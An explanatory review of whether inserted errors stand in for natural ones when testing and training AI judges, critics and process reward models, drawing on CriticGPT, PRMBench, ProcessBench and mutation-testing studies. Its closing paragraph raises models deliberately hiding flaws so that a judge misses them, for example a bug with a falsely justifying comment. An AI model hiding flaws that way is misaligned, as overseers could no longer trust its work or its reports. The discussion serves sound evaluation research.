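Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is a relative drop in the recovery rate, not a difference in percentage points. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn would recover from about 28% of errors in its own.

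The models could often correct the errors they had left alone. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. He attributes the blind spot to training examples, most of which contain no corrections. Reasoning models, whose training data contain many corrections, had little or no blind spot. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about the reasoning models that a developer would probably choose as judges in late 2026.

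The benchmark also lets us compare inserted errors with natural ones, though not very cleanly. It has three parts: trivial questions with inserted errors, school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors, and harder maths problems with errors that other models had really made. Tsui gives the success rates for two Claude models:

| Model and errors | User's turn | Own turn | Blind spot |
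|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, trivial (inserted) | 82.2% | 69.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, school maths (inserted) | 88.4% | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, harder maths (natural) | 38.2% | 8.0% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, trivial (inserted) | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, school maths (inserted) | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, harder maths (natural) | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

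When the error was in the user's turn, both models recovered from fewer of the natural errors than the inserted ones. Haiku's recovery rate fell by 50 points from school maths to harder maths, and Sonnet's fell by about 10. We can't tell how much of the fall comes from the error source, because the problems are also harder and a model has to reach the right final answer to succeed. Sonnet is the stronger model and its rate fell much less, which suggests that the difficulty of the problems explains much of the fall.

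The blind spot can also be misleading when the success rate on errors in the user's turn is low. Moving the errors to Haiku's own turn lowered its success rate by 56 points on school maths and 30 points on the harder problems. The blind spot is still larger for the harder problems, because Haiku rarely recovered from those errors in either turn.

Tsui then tested models on natural errors they had made themselves. He took three small Qwen and Llama models' wrong answers from ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, and showed each model its own answers as if the user had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

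Part of the low figure results from how the errors were collected, so it is weaker evidence than it first seems that a judge shares the author's confusion. A model sometimes notices and fixes a mistake while writing, so the collection contains only mistakes that the model has already failed to correct once. Tsui's formula can't produce a meaningful blind spot here, because the success rate in the model's own turn is zero by definition.

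Some of the problems were also too hard for the models. When Tsui left out the two hardest ProcessBench collections, the success rates on that benchmark rose from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%. A model may also detect that a solution is wrong without being able to produce the right one, so the share of errors the models detected could be much higher than the success rates. Tsui treats the figures only as a lower limit on the share of their mistakes that the models were capable of correcting.

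This selection also occurs in real use, so it isn't only a flaw in the test. When a developer asks a model to check its own finished answers, those answers no longer contain the mistakes it has already fixed. Inserted errors haven't been filtered this way, so there is good reason to expect a model to detect them more easily than its own natural errors.

To separate shared confusion from difficulty, a tester could show a model its own wrong answers and another model's wrong answers to the same problems. The tester should also give it each problem without an answer. If Llama solves 40% of the problems from scratch but corrects only 10% of its own wrong answers, seeing the wrong answer must be lowering its success rate. If it corrects far more of Qwen's wrong answers to those problems, that would be better evidence of shared confusion than the 4.3% to 10.8% figures.

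### Older evidence from software and language

Software engineers faced this question long before there were AI judges, because mutation testing makes sense only if tests that catch inserted errors also catch real ones. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that errors inserted by simple rules were about as hard to catch as real faults. Errors that people had inserted by hand seemed harder to catch than real faults, a difference in the same direction as in the CriticGPT study. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults and found that tests that caught more rule-made errors also tended to catch more real ones.

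These results are encouraging for comparing sets of tests. They don't carry over directly to judges, because a test runs the program and its result doesn't depend on how the code reads.

Security researchers use fuzzers, programs that look for crashes by feeding other software huge numbers of altered inputs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with inserted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the inserted bugs, often within hours, but none of the 50 real bugs known to be in the same programs.

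A few of the reasons are mundane. Most of the real bugs cause a visible crash only with a memory checker that the team hadn't turned on. All 17 real bugs in the program tcpdump needed command-line settings that the experiment didn't use. Other researchers had been fuzzing some of these programs for years, so the easy bugs were probably gone. The way the set of real bugs was put together affected its difficulty, as it did with *Human Detected Bugs*, but here it made the bugs harder to find.

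But the inserted bugs were also in places that were unusually easy to reach. The insertion tool put them along a path that the program had taken with an ordinary input. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of 204 inserted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers reached within an hour, while two real bugs in the program `file` were at least two functions away from that code. A bug can look realistic and still be easy to find because it is in code that runs often.

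Some of the inserted bugs had a recognisable mark. Many crashed the program only when part of the input equalled a particular number, and that number appeared in the program itself. In 24-hour runs, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without help. When Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of constants taken from each program, it found 655. A tester who saw only the second figure might have concluded that AFL had become much better at finding bugs in general.

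Language research has raised similar doubts. Researchers have trained models to check summaries by inserting simple factual errors, such as a swapped name, into the training examples. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that these inserted errors didn't reflect the ones summarization models made when they wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles in their own words.

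For machine translation, *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes how Zhou and colleagues made errors in 2021 by damaging good sentences and having a model reconstruct them, which produced fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Guerreiro and colleagues objected in 2023 that real hallucinations are fundamentally different. In their classification, some hallucinated translations repeat themselves and others have no connection with the original. Repetition is much easier to spot than a fluent mistake, so in this case the natural errors may be easier to detect than the inserted ones.

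## How critics trained on inserted errors do on natural ones

Developers also train critics on inserted errors, and the source of those errors can affect what a critic learns to look for. A critic trained on bugs that contractors wrote may become good at finding bugs like those but few others. Developers accept this risk because training a critic requires someone to judge which of two critiques is better, and that is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the response.

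### Why developers train on inserted errors

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues sampled several critiques of each answer and had contractors rank them. They trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then trained the critic with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. If the rankings are unreliable, the reward model learns to score the wrong critiques highly, and the critic learns to write them.

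The team measured reliability by how often two contractors preferred the same critique from a pair. The contractors agreed much more often on inserted bugs that came with a description than on ordinary low-rated answers. They also agreed more on whether a critique named the reference error than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

We can estimate how much this helps. Suppose one critique in each pair really is better, and each contractor independently picks it with probability a. They then agree with probability

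a² + (1 − a)².

If they agree 60% of the time, each contractor picks the worse critique in about 28% of pairs. If they agree 80% of the time, this falls to about 11%. (These agreement rates are only illustrations.)

The improvement probably comes from the description, because contractors can check each critique against it. A natural error with an equally good description might work just as well, but someone would have to find the error first.

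The team also trained critics without any tampered answers, and these did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs, which the team attributes to the unreliable rankings. The evidence is fairly thin, because GPT-4 did the scoring instead of contractors and the team gives no figures. Tampered answers also made up most of the usual training data, so removing them may have left the critics with much less to learn from. Still, training only on unaltered answers made critics worse at finding natural bugs, when we'd expect it to make them better if all that mattered was how closely the training errors matched natural ones.

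### What CriticGPT gained and lost

The version of CriticGPT trained only by reinforcement learning outperformed ChatGPT by a wider margin on inserted bugs than on detected ones. On detected bugs, it was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

A critic can learn this even if it can recognise those errors. Suppose a suspicious pattern appears in 60% of answers with a certain type of error and 10% of answers without it. If 30% of the training answers contain that type of error, 72% of the answers with the pattern have the error. If only 2% of the training answers contain it, that figure falls to 11%. Since contractors marked critiques down for false claims, a critic trained on the second set of answers would get better ratings by ignoring the pattern. If that type of error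 were common among natural ones, the critic would then miss many errors in use.

Two other things could have lowered the critic's comprehensiveness. It made fewer but more accurate claims, so it missed more problems, and OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train ChatGPT. Changing the measure from inclusion to comprehensiveness probably adds to the gap, because a critic that makes fewer claims is likely to lose more on comprehensiveness.

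For a closer comparison, the team trained another version of ChatGPT on part of its usual data, with a training time and settings similar to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without search found more problems in the detected bugs than this baseline did, and a smaller share of its claims were false. All the other critics the team compared also beat the baseline on both sets of bugs. Training on mostly inserted bugs therefore helped with natural ones more than a similar amount of ordinary ChatGPT training did. Training on well-described natural bugs might have helped even more.

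The final CriticGPT also used a search procedure that forces the critic to quote part of the answer before commenting on it. The procedure generates 28 critiques in several rounds and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where a larger λ favours longer critiques. The search improved results on both inserted and detected bugs. Some of the errors that the critic had learned to leave out may therefore have been ones it could still find when forced to comment, although longer critiques also cover more by chance.

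The team also estimates, by rough extrapolation from results on inserted bugs, that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match the reinforcement-trained critic. The figure for natural bugs is probably lower, since the critic improved less on them.

### When the inserted errors match the natural ones

McAleese and colleagues suggested that more realistic inserted errors might reduce the gap. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with models that check their own work. The approach comes from self-driving cars. A car trained only on good driving may drift out of its lane because it has never learned to recover, so engineers train it on artificially displaced views of the road.

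The team used three small models (Qwen, Gemma and Llama, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and two tasks. One was multiplying four-digit numbers, and the other was solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which some empty cell always has only one possible number. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained models on correct solutions, read the mistakes these models made, and wrote a program to imitate them. For example, the program adds a false carry to 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 to get 106,252.
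2. They trained a second copy of each model on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors. After each error came a fixed phrase announcing a mistake and then the correct step. The model learned to write the phrase and the correction but not the error.
3. They checked the program against 100 multiplication solutions with natural errors, drawing 10,000 inserted errors at each point where a model had gone wrong. For each of the three models, the draws exactly reproduced between 95% and 99% of the natural errors.
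4. They cut off solutions just after the first error and had the second copy continue. Recognition meant announcing a mistake in the next step, and correction meant then writing the right step.

The natural errors came from the copy trained only on correct solutions. In most cases, recognition was much worse on these errors:

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
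|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. When Qwen failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time. Training on inserted errors raised the share of correct final answers by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised the share by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not raise it for Gemma.

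The program inserted wrong numbers like those that models write, but it put them at random places, and models don't make mistakes at random places. Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right and learns to flag any step that differs from what it would have written. It will catch about 98% of randomly placed errors but none of its own, because it would write the same wrong number again. This is an extreme case of a judge sharing the author's confusion.

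The models must have learned more than this rule, since they recognised some natural errors. But Qwen's tendency to announce a mistake and then repeat it fits the explanation well. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that a model needs to train on the mistakes it makes in context. This may be why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts works better.

The researchers had first suspected that checking a multiplication step was as hard as doing it. They added Sudoku because its moves are easy to check, but recognition still fell from 94% to 8%. However, they checked how well the inserted errors matched natural ones only for multiplication, so some of the fall in Sudoku may come from mistakes that the program never produced. The multiplication results are therefore better evidence that matching the errors isn't enough. The study doesn't count false alarms, so we can't tell how often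 the models reported mistakes in correct steps.

These percentages probably don't carry over to large critics. The models were tiny by current standards, and they learned by copying a fixed phrase in two narrow tasks. They were also continuing their own kind of solution, whereas a critic often checks another model's work and may not share its mistakes. Studies with larger models find that training on inserted errors helps with natural ones. But the multiplication results show that a tester can't predict how a critic will do on natural errors just by checking that its training set contains the same mistakes.

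Wu and colleagues also tried asking language models to insert more realistic errors. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, which would have taught a critic to look for that statement.

### Training against an opponent

A more promising method is to train the model that inserts errors alongside the model that detects them, so that the errors get harder to find as detection improves. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) did this with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One copy, the generator, changed correct steps in mathematical solutions. The other, a process reward model, scored each step as right or wrong.

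The generator got a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the process reward model accepted, 0 for a wrong step that the model caught, and −1 for a step that was still correct. In one problem about rolling a die, the generator miscounted the odd faces early in training. Later it made subtler errors, such as taking a simple average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

The team then used the process reward model to guide four larger models through maths problems, rejecting steps it classified as wrong. The errors were natural, because the larger models made them while trying to solve the problems. Juneja and colleagues report that accuracy was 3.4 points higher than with the best competing process reward model, though a simple average of their published scores gives a gain of only about 2.3 points. Their process reward model also agreed best with human labels on part of PRM800K,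 a large set of model-written maths solutions in which people marked each step.

The process reward model still accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking that it applied, such as one that used the alternating series test on a series that didn't alternate. The team suspects that the generator struggled to make mistakes of this kind. If so, the model missed them for a similar reason to CriticGPT, which also missed errors that were rare in its training. A larger generator improved results more than a larger process reward model did, which the team thinks is because the larger generator produced a wider range of errors.

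In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar contest to train a critic that explains its verdicts. They kept an inserted error only if a separate model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the altered one.

After two rounds, the critic had improved on all three sets of natural errors. Each test used equal numbers of right and wrong steps, and the score is the average share it judged correctly:

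| Natural test set | Before the contest | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 70.8% | 77.7% |
| PRM800K | 71.0% | 75.8% |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | 54.9% | 60.5% |

On DeltaBench, the critic's detection rate fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, but the average rose because the false alarm rate fell further, from 54.1% to 31.8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms. On PRM800K, both rates improved.

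This study doesn't show that a critic can learn to find natural errors from inserted ones alone. Before the contest, Chen and colleagues had trained the critic on about 21,800 critiques of PRM800K steps, using human labels to check the verdicts. They had also used pairs from the same collection to teach the generator to turn correct steps into wrong ones, so its errors were already modelled on natural ones.

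Training also worked better when the generator and critic were more evenly matched. After one round, the generator fooled the improved critic only 13% of the time, and training on data from that pairing lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. When the team instead paired the generator with the earlier critic, the generator succeeded about a third of the time, and training on the results raised the score to 77.7%. The team suspects that the uneven pairing caused overfitting.

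Several differences could explain why these two studies succeeded where Wu and colleagues mostly failed. The two studies used models at least five times larger, their inserted errors changed as the detector improved, and their detectors checked work by other models. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

### Weaker transfer

Training also carries over less well when the inserted errors come from fixed templates in another subject. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, inserted errors into formal logic problems. A program confirmed that each altered step didn't follow from the earlier ones, then recalculated the later steps as if the altered step were true. Otherwise, the later steps would continue from the original value and contradict the altered step, giving an easy clue to the error.

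Chi and Wang trained a Llama model on these examples and tested it on the natural mathematical errors in ProcessBench. Its F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. This is a large relative improvement, but 19.2 is still a poor score. The model was also trained on logic and tested on mathematics, so we can't attribute the whole shortfall to the use of inserted errors. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors that models make in open-ended reasoning.

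Training on more kinds of inserted error seems to help a little. *PARALLAX* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on answers with swapped names, altered numbers, reversed negations or statements that went beyond the proper limits. Probes trained on one kind of change scored between 0.529 and 0.543 on RAGTruth, a collection of hallucinations in model-written text. Probes trained on all four kinds scored 0.571.

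A detector may also learn patterns specific to the model that inserted its training errors. *HalluPeer* tested this with its peer-review detectors, which were trained only on errors inserted by a Qwen model. When Mistral and Llama models inserted the test errors instead, the average F1 for detecting them changed by only 0.01 or 0.02, which is good evidence that the detectors didn't depend on Qwen's style. But all three models followed the same list of error types and the same procedure, so the detectors could still depend on something common to all the inserted errors.

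Older results from software look much worse. According to *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022), detectors trained on inserted bugs could score above 90% in tests, yet fewer than 10% of their warnings were right when they scanned real programs. The paper attributes this gap to differences between inserted and real bugs, but the rarity of real bugs could produce a similar drop by itself. Suppose a detector finds 90% of bugs and flags 10% of correct functions. It will be 90% accurate on a test where half the functions have bugs, but if only one function in 100 has a bug, about 8% of its warnings will be right, even if real bugs are as easy to find as inserted ones.

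### Training on natural errors instead

Training on natural errors doesn't guarantee a good critic either, because the errors still have to be labeled. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared three labeling methods in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The first used PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the steps. In the second, a language model judged each step. In the third, a model continued from each step eight times to see whether it reached the right answer.

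| Source of labels | Training solutions | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| A model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Continuing from each step | 860,000 | 40.1 |

The last two rows use the same solutions, so the six-point difference comes from the labels. Labeling a step by continuing from it is unreliable because a model can recover from a wrong step or make a new mistake after a correct one. Inserted errors largely avoid this problem because the tester knows which step changed. A developer who can't afford human labels may have to choose between realistic errors with unreliable labels and less realistic errors with reliable ones.

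Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, found a way to use natural solutions without any labels. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step to mark it right or wrong, and measure how probable a language model finds these signs. The score for a first error at step j is

ln p(minus after step j) + the sum of ln p(plus) after each earlier step.

One method has a language model score several solutions together, which tends to make its judgements more reliable, and trains a process reward model to choose error positions with high scores. On ProcessBench, the trained model located the first error up to 15 points more accurately than the same language model scoring one solution at a time. But the training signal comes entirely from the language model's own judgements. If the language model consistently judges a certain kind of error to be correct reasoning,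 nothing outside it corrects the mistake, whereas training on inserted errors of that kind would.

Some errors combine features of natural and inserted ones. Belikova and Rykov use the term "semi-natural" for genuine model errors collected under conditions that make errors more likely. The software bugs that an agent created while adding features are similar. Training on repairs of those bugs helped one model slightly, while training on repairs of deliberate bugs did not.

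The 2022 study of bug detectors trained them first on inserted bugs, which are plentiful, and then on real ones. It reported that the detectors worked well on current open-source programs. Chen and colleagues used the opposite order, starting with human-labelled natural errors and then adding inserted ones. Both studies reported better results on natural errors, so it isn't clear which order works better.

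## What a test score permits one to say about a judge

A detection rate is the share of errors in one test set that a judge found. Developers usually want to know more, such as how many errors the judge will miss in use, whether it is better than another judge, or whether it can do a person's job. Drawing any of these conclusions from the detection rate requires further assumptions, and some of the conclusions depend much more than others on where the errors came from.

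### "The judge misses few errors in use"

Software testers have a method called *error seeding* for estimating how many errors a review has missed. They insert known errors into a program and see what share of them the reviewers find. They then assume that the reviewers found the same share of the natural errors. If the testers insert S errors, and the reviewers find s of these and n natural errors, the estimated number of natural errors is

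nS/s.

Suppose a tester inserts 50 errors into a batch of responses, and a judge finds 40 of them along with 12 natural errors. If the judge finds natural errors at the same 80% rate, the batch had an estimated 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 natural errors, and the judge missed three. If it finds natural errors half as often as inserted ones, the estimate rises to 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30, and the judge missed 18.

The test can't distinguish these two cases, because the judge finds 40 inserted errors and 12 natural ones in both. Inserting more errors doesn't help. With 50 inserted errors, chance variation in how many the judge finds could put the estimate anywhere from about 13 to 18. With 5,000, the estimate would settle very close to 15, even if the true number were 30.

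Somebody also has to confirm the judge's 12 findings. If three are false alarms, the estimate falls from 15 to about 11.

To compare the two detection rates, the tester needs natural errors that someone found without the judge's help. Suppose an expert reads the same batch and finds ten errors, four of which the judge also found. This suggests that the judge finds 40% of natural errors and that the batch has about 30 of them. With only ten errors, the estimate is rough, and the true rate could easily be 20% or 65%. The 40% is also probably too high, because the expert and the judge will both tend to find the obvious errors.

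Even with a good estimate of the detection rate, a developer can't work out how many errors get through without knowing how often the model is wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct responses. If 20% of the model's responses are wrong, a judge that catches 80% of them leaves errors in 5% of the responses it accepts, and one that catches 40% leaves errors in 14%. But if only 2% of the model's responses are wrong, the weaker judge leaves errors in just over 1% of the responses it accepts. The developer could then truthfully say that few errors get through, even though the judge misses most of them.

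### "Judge A is better than judge B"

It seems safer to compare two judges on the same test, because if inserted errors are easier for both, the better judge should still come out ahead. But the ranking can reverse when the inserted errors have a different mix of types from the natural ones. Here is an invented example:

| Type of error | Share of inserted errors | Share of natural errors | A finds | B finds |
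|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 80% | 30% | 90% | 70% |
| Missing condition | 20% | 70% | 30% | 60% |

Judge A finds 78% of the inserted errors and judge B finds 68%, but A finds only 48% of the natural errors and B finds 63%. Neither judge finds natural errors of a given type less often than inserted ones, so the ranking reverses only because the two sets contain different mixes of error types. A leads whenever wrong numbers make up more than 60% of the errors.

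A tester who knows the natural mix can correct for this by *reweighting*. The estimated detection rate on natural errors is

the sum, over all types, of (natural share of the type) × (detection rate on inserted errors of the type).

For A, this gives 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%. The method assumes that a judge finds inserted and natural errors of the same type equally often. The ranking can stay the same even if this assumption is false. If both judges find natural errors of each type only half as often as inserted ones, their scores fall to 24% and 31.5%, and B still leads. But if B comes from the same model family as the model that wrote the responses and shares its confusions, B's rates alone might halve, and A would then lead by 48% to 31.5%.

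Reweighting can also make a result less precise. If the tester inserts 100 errors in the 80/20 mix, only 20 of them are missing conditions, and A's estimate of 48% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Inserting them in the natural 30/70 mix reduces the margin to about 8 points. A tester who doesn't know the natural mix should insert many errors of every type.

The natural mix can be hard to measure, because a count of errors people noticed will include too few of the types people miss. Using the judge in training may also change the mix. If a developer trains a model against judge A, training will probably remove wrong numbers faster than missing conditions. Once only missing conditions remain, A's detection rate will have fallen to 30%, although A hasn't changed.

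### The same judges on two benchmarks

Published scores on two mathematics benchmarks, ProcessBench and *PRMBench*, let us look for reversals among real process reward models. The errors in ProcessBench are natural, and experts located them. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses inserted errors, which GPT-4o made by altering correct solutions from PRM800K, with separate instructions for each kind of fault. It has 6,216 solutions in nine categories. Volunteers checked a tenth of them and approved more than 92% of the changes as correct and reasonable.

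Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, give scores on both benchmarks for a group of process reward models, including two versions of their own, PathFinder. They copied most of the other scores from earlier papers. Ranks are in brackets:

| Process reward model | ProcessBench (natural) | PRMBench (inserted) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 (1) | 65.5 (2) |
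| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 69.5 (2) | 67.7 (1) |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B-PRM800K | 65.2 (3) | 65.0 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 (4) | 58.3 (5) |
| ReasonEval-7B | 41.0 (5) | 60.0 (4) |
| Math-PSA-7B | 40.3 (6) | 52.3 (8) |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 38.4 (7) | 52.0 (9) |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 (8) | 47.0 (10) |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 28.4 (9) | 54.4 (6) |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 (10) | 54.2 (7) |

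(For the fourth model, Pala and colleagues print a ProcessBench average of 58.5, but the four scores behind it average 56.5.)

The benchmarks rank 37 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order. In six of the eight reversals, an RLHFlow model overtakes Math-PSA, Llemma or Math-Shepherd.

The two columns use different measures, which could explain some of these reversals. *GPRM* (2026) describes ProcessBench as a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution and PRMBench as a test of finding all the wrong steps. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the model picks the first wrong step in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts every step of a correct one. This mean is low if either rate is low. The PRMBench score is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying wrong steps and one for right steps.

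A model that approves everything therefore scores 0 on ProcessBench, but about 46 on PRMBench, where only about one step in six is wrong. RLHFlow-DeepSeek, which comes fairly close to approving everything, accepted 95% of the right steps on PRMBench and flagged only 13% of the wrong ones, yet scored 54.2. ProcessBench penalizes such a model much more. Even its few false alarms would lower its score there, because a model that accepts each right step 95% of the time will accept all nine steps of a correct solution only 63% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

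The difficulty of the problems also affects how models rank. PRM800K uses problems from the MATH collection, which is one of the four parts of ProcessBench. On that part alone, the RLHFlow models scored 33.4 and 33.8 and Math-Shepherd scored 29.5, so they rank in the same order as on PRMBench. Math-Shepherd's lead over them on ProcessBench comes from the olympiad problems, so the source of the errors probably doesn't explain these two reversals.

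The reversal at the top depends on what counts as an error. PRMBench counts redundant steps and circular reasoning as errors, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps don't affect correctness. PathFinder learned to give low scores to steps that are correct but don't help, so we'd expect it to do well on these categories. It beats the Qwen model by almost 11 points on circular reasoning. If we leave out these two categories and a third that contains no errors, its average lead shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.7.

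PathFinder's training data may also have helped it, because it included PRM800K, the source of the solutions that GPT-4o altered. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves all models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench results for this reason. Training on PRM800K can't guarantee a high rank, since Llemma also trained on it and ranks ninth. But the risk that a judge has seen the correct version of a response before the test is peculiar to tampering.

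These rankings mostly agree, and where they don't, there are good explanations other than the error source. We can't tell from them whether changing only the error source would change the ranking.

A better score for finding errors also doesn't guarantee that a judge is more useful. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models each choose the best of eight solutions to a problem. The models chose correctly between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, and their accuracy had almost no relation to their PRMBench scores for finding errors. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but was second best at choosing. With such a narrow range of accuracy, the order may be mostly due to chance. Still, a developer who wants a judge to choose between solutions should test it on that task.

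### "Critics beat people"

In the CriticGPT study, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time on detected ones, which are odds of more than 4 to 1 and about 1.7 to 1. The study's margins imply a 95% range of roughly 58% to 67% for the 62.8% figure, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference between the two rates.

The claim that AI critics beat people therefore holds for both natural and inserted bugs, but the size of the advantage on one can't be assumed for the other. The two sets of bugs also differ in severity and difficulty. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, which may have taught it to look for the kinds that contractors tend to insert, while the human critics had no such practice.

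CriticGPT still beat people on the detected bugs, which is fairly impressive because those bugs favour people. On bugs that every rater missed, its lead might be larger, or both might do badly, and we can't tell which from either set of bugs.

The critics outperformed experienced contractors from OpenAI's usual pool, but McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could do better than the models. They give three main reasons, in order of importance, why the contractors did worse on inserted bugs: they made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant programming library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. OpenAI might have narrowed the gap by asking for longer reviews or choosing reviewers who knew the library.

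A preference isn't a detection rate either. On the detected bugs, human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's. Critiques by contractors working with CriticGPT beat those by contractors alone 60.4% of the time. CriticGPT's own critiques did so about as often, but had more spurious complaints. A developer deciding whether to replace human reviewers would need to know how much harm those complaints do, which the 80% figure doesn't measure.

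### "Judges fail even on easy errors, so they are weak"

Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. If so, a judge that misses many inserted errors should miss at least as many natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* makes this argument about the contradictions it inserted into conference papers. Its own review system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim, but the next best system caught only about a quarter as many.

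The paper also tested the systems on real errors, using papers whose authors had withdrawn them and explained why. All the systems did worse on these. The best one raised a concern similar to the author's explanation in 26% of cases and matched it exactly in 16%. This fits the argument, but most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the systems had been designed for machine-learning conferences. Some explanations were also too vague to match reliably; for example, one author wrote only that there is a flaw in Lemma 9.

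The argument fails if the inserted errors aren't easier to find than natural ones. OpenAI's contractors, for example, looked for bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. An error in one sentence of a long paper may also be harder to find than a natural mistake that affects every later result. A visible trace of editing doesn't necessarily help the judge either. If a model rewrites a clumsy but correct passage as a fluent but wrong one, a judge that prefers fluent writing may trust the wrong version more.

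A judge can also score low for reasons other than weakness. The systems in *Beyond Imitation* were writing ordinary reviews, and a reviewer may notice a contradiction in a minor detail and decide not to mention it. Consistent with this, the systems caught fewer contradictions the further they were from a main claim. But this explanation doesn't apply to missed contradictions of the main claims themselves.

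The marking may also be too strict. A model, o3, decided whether each review had identified the contradiction, and in a check on the paper's own system it recognised only 86.8% of the correct findings. If it recognises the same share of correct findings for every system, a reported detection rate of 70% should be about 81%. Systems that score below 20% would gain about three percentage points at most.

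Giving a test to people is one good way to check whether it is fair. On PRMBench, people scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8, so most of the errors could be found. GPT-4o flagged 58% of the wrong steps. Mistakes in constructing the set can't explain many of its misses, since volunteers approved more than 92% of the changes they checked.

A low detection rate is therefore good evidence of a weakness, whether or not natural errors are harder, if the test's errors are real, the judge could see them, and people can find them. But the weakness may be limited to the kinds of error in the test. Judge B in the earlier example misses 32% of the inserted errors but is still the better judge for natural ones.

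### Choosing errors for a purpose

Inserted errors are usually better than natural ones for finding a judge's weaknesses. A tester can insert the same number of each type into the same responses, so differences in difficulty between responses don't affect the comparison. On PRMBench, the dedicated process reward models averaged 64.2 on false statements made with great confidence and 54.4 on missing conditions. People scored 86.1 and 81.6, a gap less than half as large. A set of natural errors might contain too few missing conditions to reveal this weakness in the models. A developer could respond to it by adding training examples with missing conditions.

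To estimate how well a judge will perform in use, a tester needs natural errors from the model that the judge will check. The responses should be a random sample of that model's work, and experts should read all of them, including those that nobody has complained about. The tester can add inserted errors to cover types that are rare but serious. If one response in 10,000 contains a dangerous drug dose, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. The tester should report the detection rate on inserted errors separately, because combining them with the natural errors would make the rare types seem far more common than they are.

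Some developers also worry that a model might hide flaws on purpose. Inserted errors may resemble such flaws more closely than natural errors do. A model makes many natural errors because it doesn't know the right answer, and a judge may share its ignorance. A model that hides a flaw knows that the work is wrong and can choose a flaw it expects the judge to miss. OpenAI's contractors did something similar when they tried their inserted bugs on a critic. Some insertions that look unrealistic as honest mistakes are also suitable for testing whether a judge catches hidden flaws, such as a bug with a code comment that falsely justifies it.

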